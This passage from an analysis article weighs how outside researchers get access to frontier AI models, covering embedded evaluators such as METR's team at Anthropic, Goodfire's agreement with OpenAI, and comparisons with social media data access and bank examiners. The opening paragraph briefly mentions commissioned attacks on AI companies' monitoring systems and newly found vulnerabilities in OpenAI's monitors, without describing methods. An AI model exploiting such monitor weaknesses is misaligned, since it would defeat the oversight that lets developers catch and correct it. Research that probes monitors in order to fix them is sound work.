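Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is the most likely to survive without public pressure. OpenAI's researchers are the main readers of the findings and will use them to improve models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Companies would also have some reason to keep commissioning attacks on their monitoring systems, since they want to know about vulnerabilities whether or not anyone else is interested. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring systems. In both cases, though, the company's commercial interest is in getting problems fixed, which it could do without letting outsiders publish anything.

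### A few people inside, everyone else outside

Six evaluators at a company with about 5,000 employees is roughly one for every 800 employees. Suppose 20 outsiders across all companies, in a field of 500, got exactly the same access as insiders, and this made each of them 1.5 times as productive. The field would get only 2% more done, and the typical researcher's access gap would not change.

The benefit is smaller in practice because the companies gave evaluators access for assessing the companies' models and practices, not for their other research. Apollo, for example, gets "tools and compute" for testing OpenAI's models, but that promise doesn't cover its other projects.

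METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company let METR use such tokens on its newest internal model, METR's access would be much closer to that of the company's own staff, but few other groups have similar relationships with the companies.

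Embedded work also suits large organisations best. METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, can spare six people, but a three-person nonprofit would have to stop its own research to send even one person to a developer's office for four months. A philosopher who wants a better model to help her think through arguments about AI has nothing to offer as an assessor, so she can't get access this way.

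Researchers who never work inside a lab can still benefit from what evaluators publish. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed gave them a figure that didn't come from the company's staff survey. If later reports show how strong the internal models are and how long employees have had them, outsiders will at least know how far their access lags behind that of employees, and they will have better evidence when they argue for closing the gap.

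### Social media platforms and banks

Social media companies once voluntarily gave researchers useful access. Twitter let them collect posts through a free API until 2023, and Meta offered CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, until August 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying risks to society. The Twitter and Meta closures show that relying on voluntary access is risky, and OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service is a similar case.

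But most outsiders want something that AI companies also want to sell. Twitter's business didn't depend on giving academics its data, whereas OpenAI loses revenue if it stops selling its models, so AI researchers keep more access through ordinary commerce. The legal remedy for social media, a right to data that lets researchers study a platform's effects, also wouldn't transfer easily to AI. A similar right might let researchers study a model's behaviour or how people use it, without letting them use the newest model for their own projects.

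Anthropic has tried something close to platform data access. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied a sample of about 250,000 conversations for roughly 60 days. They worked from aggregate results, which Anthropic later published, and never saw the raw transcripts or users' identities. This protects privacy well, but researchers who can't read the conversations may miss what is unusual about them.

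Anthropic prefers to compare METR's team with bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits in one respect, since someone who works in the building every day can notice things a company would leave out of a prepared report. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and advises readers to treat its findings as results from a pilot project.

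The difference in numbers is easier to fix than the difference in power. A bank can't choose its supervisor or dismiss its examiners, and the supervisor can order it to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR, and METR's main power is to publish. It has more freedom to do that than US bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are generally confidential.

Even a bank examiner's legal powers would do little to give outside researchers the same access as a lab's staff. An examiner can read every loan file, but she can't borrow the bank's money for her own project. If Congress gave METR's team the same authority at Anthropic, the team could inspect more of the company, but METR's other researchers would still have to wait for the next model to go on sale.
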